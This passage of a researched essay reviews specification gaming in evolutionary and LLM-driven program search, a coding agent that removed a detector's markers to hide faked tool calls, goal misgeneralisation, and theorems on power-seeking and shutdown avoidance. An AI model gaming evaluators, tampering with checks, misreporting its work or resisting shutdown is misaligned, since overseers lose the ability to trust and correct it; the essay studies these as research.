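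But the robot experiments come from one research group and use nearly the same arena, so they are effectively tests of a single system. The researchers also built in much of the setup, including the lights, the cameras and a food source too small for everyone. This was the breeder setting, in which the robots did not copy themselves. The results show what selection can do when competitors share a signal, but they are only indirect evidence about selfish replication.

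Ofria's organisms, by contrast, did copy themselves, and the fixed inputs that let them tell the test from normal life were an oversight. However, the case is a first-hand anecdote, with no count of how many populations evolved the trick or failed to. The magazine's version appeared 13 years before the collection, but it also came from Ofria, so it is not independent confirmation. The two versions also differ slightly. In the earlier one, organisms that received the test's numbers stopped processing them, and in the later one, they stopped copying, though either response would have got them through the test.

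The mimicry experiment by Lehmann and colleagues comes closest to combining these strengths. It used self-copying programs and 30 populations at each level of poison, but its mimics were given a ready-made disguise. The Stringmol parasites that passed the replicators' checks had no supplied disguise and might count as functionally deceptive, although they often passed using inherited code and had not evolved to imitate replicators.

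The PNAS claim that selfish replication "reliably" leads to deception therefore has less support than the corresponding claim about parasites. Deception depends more on the environment, because other organisms or a test must already respond to something a program can change. When they did and interests conflicted, deceptive or concealing behaviour evolved in nearly every population that researchers counted. In the robot experiments, changing only which robots were related, or only whether individuals or colonies competed, was enough to produce helpful signals instead.

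## What evolves when people choose the score?

Most practical uses of evolution in computing belong to the breeder setting, in which an engineer defines the score and the system copies the variants. A variant therefore gains nothing by copying itself or parasitizing others, and can leave more copies only by scoring higher.

However, selection favours unintended ways of raising the score just as strongly as intended ones, and the unintended ones are often easier to reach by small random changes. The result is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated criterion without doing what the engineer intended. Lehman and colleagues think this is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its users.

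### Four scores that went wrong

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small networks driving their joints. He wanted them to walk, so he scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Selection produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over instead of walking, and some somersaulted to get further.

This worked because a creature could score well just by being tall. As a rough estimate, when a rigid pole falls over without slipping, its centre moves sideways by half the pole's height. A ten-metre pole therefore travels five metres, averaging half a metre per second over ten seconds, without moving a joint. Doubling the height doubles the score, whereas walking requires several limbs to move in the right order. Sims fixed the problem by letting each creature collapse before he started measuring.

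Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. He then scored each creature by the greatest height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so that a motionless tower would gain nothing.

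Some very tall creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each was made of a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. It never really jumped, and its score depended on the length of the pole. Lehman and colleagues do not describe a third score.

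GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made it return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to every candidate. When researchers limited processor time, GenProg produced programs that slept forever and used none. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scores or forbidding certain operations.

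The fourth case comes from Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune's research on learning. Their neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The correct answers changed at random every generation, so evolution could not build them in. Yet the best networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network only needed to do the opposite of what had been right last time. Presenting the objects in random order removed this shortcut.

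### The measure, the simulator and the data

The falling walkers, the pole-shaped jumpers and the empty list all scored well because the measure did not require the intended behaviour. The simulated physics and the tests worked properly. The food and poison networks scored well by using a pattern in the data that their makers had overlooked.

Lehman and colleagues also describe several cases where the simulator was at fault. Sims's swimming creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, because this built up errors in the simulator's approximate arithmetic that pushed them through the water. In 1997 Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. The software applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing.

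Fixing one flaw may only expose another. William Punch worked with physicists to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the evolved solution put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, but the next solution broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Ofria's first fix to his test for Avida organisms was also not enough.

The candidate that deleted the answer files changed the scoring apparatus itself, so its behaviour fits none of these categories well. Selection did not favour the deletion, although it looks more like cheating than anything else in the collection, because every candidate received a perfect score afterwards and the one that deleted the files gained no advantage. In terms of the Price equation, the covariance between deleting the files and leaving copies was zero. Selection would have favoured deletion only if it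 had raised that candidate's score more than its competitors' scores, for instance if the system had restored the files before testing the next candidate.

### Would the behaviour outlast the score?

An exploit would be evidence of a drive if it persisted after it stopped raising the score. None of the four cases shows this. Falling over no longer raised the score after Sims changed his procedure, and his creatures evolved many other ways of moving. Doing the opposite of last time is no better than guessing when the order is random.

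Tall bodies evolved under both of Krcah's scores, which comes closest to showing that a disposition carried over from one score to the other. The tall jumpers don't show this, because the sets of experiments were separate and height could raise either score.

These cases are also a poor test of persistence, because the researchers wanted to remove the exploit, not find out how long it would last. A better experiment would keep the evolved population, change the score and measure how quickly the old behaviour disappeared, especially when it only slightly lowered the new score.

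Breeding can also produce behavior that harms competitors. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. One player evolved to make a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their record of the board to include that square, ran out of memory, crashed and lost. The robots that lit up away from food also did better when others did worse. Any argument that breeding keeps AI docile has to account for scores that depend on beating someone.

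### Counting the exploits

The anecdotes cannot show how common specification gaming is, because the collection's organisers chose them for being surprising. The individual stories are fairly credible, since most contributors described their own work, but the contributors' view that such exploits are common rests on their judgement rather than a count.

GenProg's developers had reported that their program-repair tool fixed 55 of 105 defects. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) rechecked those repairs in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 defects, none of the reported repairs gave the right output even on the original test inputs. Some tests had checked only whether the program finished without signalling an error. The other 18 defects had repairs that gave the right outputs on those inputs, but GenProg had correctly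 fixed only two of them.

For 16 of 18 defects, the repaired program passed proper checks on the test inputs but was still incorrect. GenProg had produced 110 repairs that passed these checks, and 104 of them amounted to deleting part of what the program did. Some of the deletions created security holes. When Qi and colleagues reran GenProg with stronger tests on the defects it had repaired incorrectly, it found no repairs.

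Selection was not the main cause, though. RSRepair, a similar system that tries changes at random, correctly fixed only two of 24 defects, and most of its passing repairs were deletions too. Qi and colleagues then wrote a program called Kali that can only remove functionality. It found passing repairs for 27 defects, compared with GenProg's 18. Most of the faulty programs initially failed only one test, so partial repairs scored no better than no repair, and selection could not favor them. Weak tests can therefore produce this kind of gaming under any sufficiently broad search.

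The problem occurred in Java programs as well as C programs. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) cites a check of 42 passing Java repairs from GenProg and two other systems. Only eight of the repairs were undoubtedly correct.

### When a language model writes the mutations

In newer systems, a language model replaces random mutation. The system gives the model a high-scoring program and prompts it to write a better version. A separate program, the evaluator, scores the result, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. This is still a breeder setting, but the variation is no longer blind, because the model can reason about the task and sometimes read the scoring code.

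AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system of this type, has produced new mathematical constructions as well as exploits. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and described a "cheating phenomenon". For example, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator checks only selected points. A program can then score well with a function that is negative between those points.

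In a three-month study, 11 mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve. One mathematician found that AlphaEvolve had defined a new type of list whose "length" meant something else. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes such exploits as frequent but gives no rate. They occurred even though an AI critic examined each experiment for loopholes before it started.

An exploit can also be very simple. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that decide which parts of a language model's working memory to discard. The score measured how well the model still answered questions about a long text. One mutation removed the short piece of code that limited how much the program kept, so the program kept everything and scored very well. The researchers then changed the evaluator to reject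 any output that broke the rules on how much to keep, instead of giving it a low score.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the highest-scoring program in a run had really done its job. The researchers examined 600 runs, 40 for each combination of five tasks and three search methods, and checked the top program in every run where they could.

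| Task | What the evaluator accepted | Runs in which such a program came top |
|---|---|---|
| Serving a language model's users | Answering 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Scheduling transactions | Placing 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | Sending no data | 2 of 113 |
| Planning a data broadcast | Misreporting the price | 2 of 113 |
| Packing circles in a square | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
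| Placing points in a triangle | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

The evaluators for the last two tasks checked the output properly, which probably explains the zeros, although the tasks differ in other ways too.

Even a rate of 3 in 120 matters, because people usually make many runs and keep the best result. If each run has a 2.5% chance of ending in an exploit, at least one of 40 runs will do so about 64% of the time, and people will keep the exploit if it outscores the legitimate programs. This happened with the transactions. The best program scored about five times as well as the best programs that a model had written without any evolution, but that advantage shrank to 2% when Oved and colleagues counted only programs that placed every transaction. Selection also spread the exploit within runs, and in the worst run the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it.

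The choice of model also matters. Oved and colleagues used GPT-5 mini for their main runs. When they repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of the 118 winning programs they checked left out a transaction.

According to *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026), more capable models may find more exploits. Two OpenAI models wrote programs to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. Good solutions reach about 2.636. In runs without a check for exploits, the stronger model produced programs with scores above ten billion. With a check, 8% to 17% of its programs counted as exploits, compared with none from the smaller model. The smaller model wrote fewer programs, but at a rate of 8%, about 30 of its roughly 376 programs would have been exploits.

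This is weak evidence for a general trend, since it covers one task and two models, with two runs per condition, and another language model decided what counted as an exploit. After discarding the impossible scores, Ishibashi and colleagues found that the unchecked runs had still produced packings as good as the best from the checked runs.

Selection on a flawed score does not always lead to gaming. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) evolved a language model's weights directly. They made 30 slightly different copies by adding random noise, scored each one and shifted the model towards the changes that had scored well. The score rewarded answers for being close in length to the shortest correct answer, regardless of their content. Reinforcement learning with this score sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless the researchers penalised the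 model strongly enough for drifting from its original behaviour. The evolutionary method reached similar scores without producing such strings, in four runs at each of two settings.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that their method favours behaviour that still works when the weights change slightly, whereas a narrow trick may fail. They have not tested this explanation directly, and their comparison used one model and one simple task.

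### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues' *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that rewrite themselves. Each agent is a program that lets a fixed language model use tools, such as a file editor, to solve programming tasks. In every round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its performance, proposes an improvement and edits a copy of its code. The system then tests the new agent. After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%.

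This arrangement comes closer to self-replication than most breeding does, because the parent writes its own offspring. The system also discarded any offspring that could no longer edit code, so an agent needed that ability to have descendants. But the agents could not change the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, so an agent could gain more offspring only through its score.

In a separate run, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a fix for imaginary tool calls. The language model sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result without using the tool, for example reporting that all tests had passed when it had run none. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code add special markers to its records whenever it really used a tool. Markers in the model's ordinary text meant that it was imitating a tool call. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn up to one point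 for avoiding such imitations and a second for using tools every time it called the model.

One agent reached an average of 1.67 legitimately, after its lineage had improved the records and begun stripping imaginary tool calls from the text. Another reached the maximum of 2 after two modifications, by removing the code that added the markers despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool calls, but the detector no longer had markers to find.

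The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents because they had seen more exploits when it was visible, though they give no figures. Hiding the code did not prevent this exploit, because the agents could still edit the part of the program that supplied the detector's evidence. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future systems might include a part that agents cannot modify, which could evaluate the rest and stop it if necessary.

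The agent may have broken the detector by accident while tidying up. Comments in its new code describe the change as a switch to a more structured format for the records, though the language model could have written them to cover up tampering. In either case, the perfect score would make the agent a likely parent, so the exploit could spread without any intention behind it. Any intention to cheat may have come from the language model's earlier training, where reward hacking is also a known problem, rather than from selection among the agents.

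Some of what evolved was still useful under a different score. The best agent from the SWE-bench run solved 28.9% of the tasks on Polyglot, another programming benchmark, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The improvements that carried over were skills, such as better file editing and comparing several attempts at a solution. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the agent that removed the markers would also disable a different check.

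## Do evolved agents come to want what they were selected for?

Selection acts on what a system does, so two systems that behave alike leave the same number of copies, even if different drives produce the behaviour. We therefore can't infer from a long record of success under one criterion what a system would do if its circumstances changed.

### A forager that likes sweetness

In a hypothetical population, each forager eats 60 items of food in its lifetime and produces one offspring for every 20 of those items that are fruit. The foragers learn what to eat from an inner reward, a signal that strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it. Sweetness triggers the signal in some foragers, absorbed energy does in others, and the birth of an offspring does in a few.

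At first, fruit is the only sweet food, and all the foragers have learned to eat nothing else. Then a berry spreads that tastes sweet but contains no energy.

| Inner reward | Offspring before the berry | Offspring if the berry is as sweet and common as fruit | Offspring if the berry is sweeter and plentiful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Energy absorbed | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Birth of an offspring | 3 | 3 | 3 |

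Before the berry spreads, the Price equation's covariance between reward type and number of copies is zero, so selection favours none of the three types. Afterwards, selection works against the sweetness type. Suppose the berry is as sweet as fruit, and one forager in 100 has the energy reward while the rest have the sweetness reward. The ratio of energy types to sweetness types then doubles each generation, and energy types are the majority after seven generations. If no forager has a better reward than sweetness, selection has no alternative to favour, and a berry sweeter than fruit wipes out the population.

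Greater ability doesn't help the sweetness type, because the sharp eyesight that once found fruit now finds berries.

An offspring reward looks as good as an energy reward in the table only because the table leaves out learning. A forager rewarded for offspring gets three signals in its life, each long after the meals that made it possible. Sweetness provides a signal with every piece of fruit, so a young forager can learn from it quickly.

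### Preferences that evolved

In 1991, David Ackley and Michael Littman let their simulated agents' inner reward evolve. The agents move around a grid with food, predators and hiding places. They reproduce once they have enough energy, and the simulation doesn't use a score to select parents.

Each agent has two small neural networks, as Mitchell and Forrest (1993) explain in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. The evaluation network turns what the agent senses into a number that rates its situation. The action network chooses where to move. An agent inherits both, but its evaluation network stays fixed for life, while its action network learns. At each step, the agent compares its current evaluation with the previous one. If the number rises, learning makes the last action more likely in similar situations, and if it falls, less likely. Offspring inherit an agent's genes but not what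 it learned.

Ackley and Littman compared how long populations lasted before dying out. Those that both evolved and learned lasted longest, those that only learned lasted nearly as long, and those that only evolved died out much sooner. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo report in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the original paper gave no measures of statistical uncertainty and few of the settings. They rebuilt the simulated world and ran 4,000 trials of each kind, stopping any trial that reached 2,000 steps.

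| Population | Average survival in steps | Trials that reached 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 9% |
| Fixed networks, neither evolving nor learning | 905 | 3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 2% |

Populations that only learned did almost as well as those that also evolved, so most of the benefit did not come from inherited preferences. Evolution alone did worse than random movement, perhaps because 2,000 steps was too short for selection to produce useful behaviour. The design of the learner mattered more than whether agents also evolved. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with short lists of adjustable if-then rules, agents that only learned survived for 1,149 steps on average, longer than neural-network agents that both learned and evolved.

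The genes in Ackley and Littman's runs are better evidence that preferences evolved. When a gene matters for survival, selection removes most mutants and the gene stays much the same across the population, while mutations accumulate in genes that don't matter. Early in the runs, the genes for valuing nearby food were fairly uniform, but those for the initial action network varied. Agents inherited a preference, roughly "being near food is good", and learned to approach food.

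Later the pattern reversed. Approaching food had become inborn, so agents no longer needed a preference for food to learn it, and the genes for that preference began to vary. Ackley and Littman saw this as a version of the Baldwin effect, in which learning keeps organisms alive long enough for evolution to make the learned behavior inborn.

They also described an effect they called shielding. Once agents had an inborn skill at evading predators, a badly adapted evaluation network did them little harm, so selection did not correct it. An agent's preferences can therefore drift away from what helps it reproduce, and this may not show in its behaviour until it has to learn something new.

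How often this happens is unknown. Mitchell and Forrest noted that nobody had fully analysed the Baldwin effect in these runs or measured its strength. The 2026 trials were too short to settle the question, since the original paper reported these effects over more than three million steps, at least 1,500 times as long as the trials.

### Why the best reward may not be fitness

In Ackley and Littman's world, preferences drifted when they stopped mattering. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, showed that selection can also favour a gap between reward and fitness. They defined the best reward function as

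r* = arg maxᵣ E[F(h)]

where *h* is everything that happens in an agent's life, *F* is the fitness it achieves and *r* is the reward function it learns from. To find *r**, one lets agents learn with each candidate reward in many sampled environments and keeps the reward that leads to the highest average fitness. One of the candidates rewards fitness directly, so the best reward can never do worse than that.

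In one experiment, an agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. A closed box contained food, but the food escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening the box. Open boxes closed again at random, after ten steps on average. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions and measured the fitness of each by how much food the agent ate.

The best reward function rewarded eating most, but also gave hungry agents a smaller reward for having just opened a box. Agents with this reward function ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. With the best reward based only on fitness, agents mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close.

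In a second version, the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life. Agents that found opening boxes rewarding "played" with them anyway, so they already knew where to go when the food arrived. This preference had to be moderate, because some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open more often but neglect to eat.

The gap in fitness was much larger in another experiment. An agent searched for worms at the ends of three dead-end corridors and could see a worm only on reaching it. Each time the agent ate one, the next appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent built a model of its world from experience and used it to plan, but the model worked as if the current observation contained all the information the agent needed.

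The researchers combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty. The novelty reward was 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same place.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on novelty | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

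Fitness alone did so badly because the agent's model predicted food where it had found food before, but no new worm appeared there until the agent had eaten somewhere else, so the agent got stuck. The novelty reward kept it moving through the corridors, even though its model was still wrong.

The preference for novelty made up for the agent's lack of memory. By a rough count, an agent that remembered which corridors it had just checked would need about nine steps per worm and could eat more than a thousand. Singh and colleagues accept that an agent would do well with a reward for fitness alone if it had enough time and understood the world well enough. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argued that if people fully understood the world, evolution would give them a desire for descendants rather than for food or sex.

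So limited learners benefit from wanting things that lead to fitness, and the benefit shrinks as they become more capable. But a reward that suits a limited learner may remain after the limits are gone. If the worm-eater could suddenly see the worms, its reward would still favour novelty far more than eating.

This agent has a goal in the full sense, since it represents outcomes and chooses actions to reach them. Ackley and Littman's agents only had drives, because they learned from changes in their evaluations without looking ahead. Neither experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how often evolution would find such rewards. The researchers searched the candidate rewards systematically instead of evolving them, and they included novelty because they expected it to help.

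Learning from an inner reward can work against selection. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) found that simulated agents could unlearn mating this way. One possible remedy is to let the reward change during an agent's life. Bailey (2024), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested such a method in a simplified ecosystem. The method could help a forager stop eating useless berries without waiting for selection, but only if the rule for changing the reward responds to the right things.

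### Mesa-optimisation and the coin

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) applied the same concern to machine learning. Training searches for a model that scores well, and the result may be a mesa-optimiser, a model that itself searches among possible plans or outputs for those that best meet an objective it represents internally. That objective may differ from the one used in training, even if both favour the same behaviour there. Unlike the planner in the worm experiment, which people built, a mesa-optimiser arises during training.

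*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains the best-known demonstration of a related problem. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully.

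This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. It differs from specification gaming because the reward was correct. Reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together in training, so the reward strengthened both equally. Placing the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels made the failure much rarer.

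Running right need not be a goal, since a network could do it out of habit, without representing the end of the level. In 2023, Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked inside a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven internal channels that tracked the cheese's position, and they could partly steer the network to other places by editing its activity.

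There is now also evidence that neural networks can learn to search. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found that they could read the best move two turns ahead from the internal activity of a strong chess network. A year later, Thomas Bush and colleagues showed that a network trained on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban forms plans internally, and that altering those plans changes its behaviour. Nobody had built planning into the Sokoban network, so the central idea of mesa-optimisation is no longer speculative. In both cases, however, the search served the training objective. The maze network is better evidence of a learned goal that differs from the intended one, but it seems to have had several goals, depending on the situation. In language models, a drive to seek reward for its own sake could also produce the same behaviour during training.

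### The argument from human evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute see humans as a clear example of agents that did not come to want what they were selected for. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, but people eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They did not adopt reproduction as their aim even when they became able to reason about it. "Instead, they invent condoms," Soares wrote in a passage quoted by the essay *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*.

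Soares expects a similar change in AI, which he calls the sharp left turn. He predicts that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new situations, but whatever made it behave well will not. On this view, training an AI towards an intended goal will not give it that goal.

Contraception shows that selection for fitness can produce beings who understand fitness and don't pursue it. But human evolution is only one example, so it can't by itself justify concluding that AI training will fail.

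One reason humans did not evolve to pursue fitness is that our ape ancestors, as Soares's own passage acknowledges, could not reason about it. Selection could hardly favour a desire for something that no brain could represent. Language models, by contrast, learn many human concepts from text before anyone trains them to act on them, so the intended goal is at least available. That removes one obstacle, but a model can understand a goal without pursuing it. Among the foragers, the offspring reward was available from the start, and selection still did not favour it over sweetness until the berry appeared.

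*Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for genetic fitness, calling it technically incorrect shorthand. The Price equation partly supports this objection, because fitness enters it as *W*, the number of copies, while what spreads is some trait *z*, such as a liking for sweetness. Describing fitness as a goal that evolution tried to put into people's heads is therefore misleading. But reward in AI training works in much the same way, because it determines which behaviours training strengthens without necessarily becoming something the model wants. The objection therefore does more to correct the argument's wording than to show that agents come to want what they were selected for. The essay also suggests that evolution may be weak evidence that AI will continue to pursue human values.

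### Two levels of learning

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), the AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that the analogy compares the wrong processes. Evolution shaped the brain's learning rules and rewards, and people then acquired their values by learning during their lives. In his account, a generation of animals performs many billions of steps of learning, but what they learn is lost when they die, and only slight changes in the balance of inherited traits remain. Human abilities grew rapidly once culture let people pass on what they had learned. AI training directly adjusts the network that acts and keeps the results, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump in ability.

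*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls this account of evolutionary history misleading. Other animals do pass on some of what they learn. Young songbirds, for example, learn songs from adults. Culture may still explain the human take-off, but only if humans passed on much more than other animals, or did so more accurately.

Ackley and Littman's agents have the structure that Pope describes. Their evaluation networks evolve, while what their action networks learn is lost when the agents die. Ordinary reinforcement learning resembles only this learning within a lifetime, with people supplying the reward. Pope is therefore right that most AI training lacks one source of the gap between what humans want and what they were selected for.

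But it is not the only source. The coin agent had no inherited inner reward and no ancestors, and it still learned to run to the wrong place because two outcomes always coincided in its training environment. Pope's argument is much stronger against a sudden leap in abilities than against a mismatch between what training rewards and what a model pursues.

### Do human numbers show a match?

*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* accepts that people rarely try to maximise their fitness but argues that only the result matters. By that measure, humans are more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical species of great ape. The essay also argues that if intelligence regularly broke the link between brains and reproduction, there should be ruins left by intelligent species that stopped having children.

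The missing ruins are weak evidence because, as far as anyone knows, human-level culture has appeared only once on Earth. The essay also concedes that we could only find ourselves in a species that had survived.

A commenter called TekhneMakre used an imaginary gene to illustrate a different problem with the numbers. Its carriers always have slightly more offspring than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene slightly reduces how many offspring everyone has. Suppose carriers leave 1.1 offspring and others leave 1 when the gene is rare, but only 0.88 and 0.8 when almost everyone has it. The gene still spreads, because carriers always leave 10% more offspring than others, but the population ends up shrinking by about 12% per generation.

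Selection within a species therefore favours a larger share of the gene pool, not a larger population, so human population growth can't show that people do what this selection favours. The essay's author replied that selection also acts on groups and species. That is true, but critics in the discussion argued that most selection takes place among genes within a species.

The essay is more persuasive about outcomes. Anyone who trains an AI cares mainly about what it does, and imperfect drives can produce good results for a long time. According to the essay, some form of contraception has existed for thousands of years, yet hunger and sexual desire evidently kept people reproducing. But the foragers also did well until the berry appeared. One commenter put the world's fertility rate at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, with many developed countries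 below that level. So people's behavior seems furthest from what selection favored where they have the most control over how many children they have.

Other commenters expected selection to correct this, because people who want children will leave more descendants than people who only want sex. A similar correction took the foragers seven generations, which would be roughly 175 years for humans, even though the better type of forager had twice as many offspring. Few inherited differences between people are likely to have so large an effect, and culture can change much faster than inherited traits. People can retrain an AI far more quickly, but they first have to notice that its goals differ from the ones they intended.

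## Do instrumental convergence arguments predict the same drives?

Instrumental convergence is another proposed explanation, besides selection, for drives that nobody asked for. Under this thesis, agents with very different goals, wherever those goals came from, should all try to survive and gather resources, because an agent that no longer exists can't reach its goal and one without resources will struggle to. The predicted drives overlap with those of digital organisms, but the thesis derives them from planning, whereas selection works through copying.

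### The argument in words

An early and influential version comes from Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*. By drives he means tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expects them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. In outline, the argument has four premises:

1. The system has goals and chooses the actions it expects to serve them best.
2. For almost any goal, success becomes less likely if something destroys the system, changes its goals or deprives it of resources.
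3. The system understands itself and its surroundings well enough to recognise this.
4. Nothing in its goals or design outweighs these reasons.

Omohundro concludes that the system will protect itself, keep its goals unchanged, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He makes an exception for some unusual systems that would want to change their own goals.

He also expects advanced systems to improve themselves and to make their goals precise. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), he used the example of a chess program that is also meant to play checkers. The program has to decide how much each game matters, and it can record the answer in a utility function, which gives every outcome a number.

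Nick Bostrom stated a more general version in 2012. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the premise of Bostrom's argument from its conclusion. The premise is that some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". The conclusion is that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. Survival and resources are the usual examples, and later writers often group them as power.

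In both versions, self-preservation is a means to the agent's other goals. An agent whose only goal is to finish a calculation has a reason to avoid shutdown until it has the answer, but not afterwards. The fourth premise also allows for agents that care more about something else. The argument therefore predicts a tendency toward self-preservation whose strength depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have to give up to survive.

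### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the vague "wide range" of goals with a count of the reward functions that make a particular action optimal. In their model, the world is a finite set of states, and an agent moves between them by choosing actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

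Suppose a robot can either shut down permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms. It maximizes its average reward over the long run, so only the final state matters. We don't know its reward function, so we treat the rewards of the four final states as independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Each state is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is optimal with probability 3/4. With *n* rooms, the probability is *n*/(*n* + 1).

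The theorem doesn't require independent rewards. Any four different rewards, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four states in 24 orders. The off state gets the 9 in six of these orders, and a room gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if the options after one action include a relabelled copy of the options after another, at least as many reshufflings of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

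They illustrate the result with the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game stays in one "game over" state, whereas a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most are nothing like the game's usual score.

Turner and colleagues also define the power of a state *s* as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

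where *V*\* is the total reward that an optimal policy collects from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer influence. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front converts a total into an average per step. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the robot can choose any of the three rooms has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

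An action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one of their examples, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4, and the alternative leads to a state with a power of 2/3. But the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a detour for most reward functions.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds that the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues point out that learned policies are rarely optimal and that designers don't choose reward functions at random. They also conjecture, but have not proved, that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

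### Goals that fit the training

Training shapes an agent's goals, so we may learn little about a trained agent by counting over all possible reward functions. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) therefore count only goals that fit what the agent did in training. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's action was the best available in each state it visited during training. For the agent that learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin always was, this set includes goals that reward the coin and goals that reward the end.

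Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on. Their proof works by swapping rewards:

1. Take any goal in the set that makes shutting down optimal.
2. Swap the reward for the shutdown state with the reward for a state that the agent could reach and keep returning to.
3. Neither state occurred in training, so the new goal fits the agent's training behaviour equally well and also belongs to the set.
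4. In this model, an agent collects the shutdown state's reward only once, but it can collect the other state's reward repeatedly. If later rewards count for enough, the swap makes carrying on optimal.

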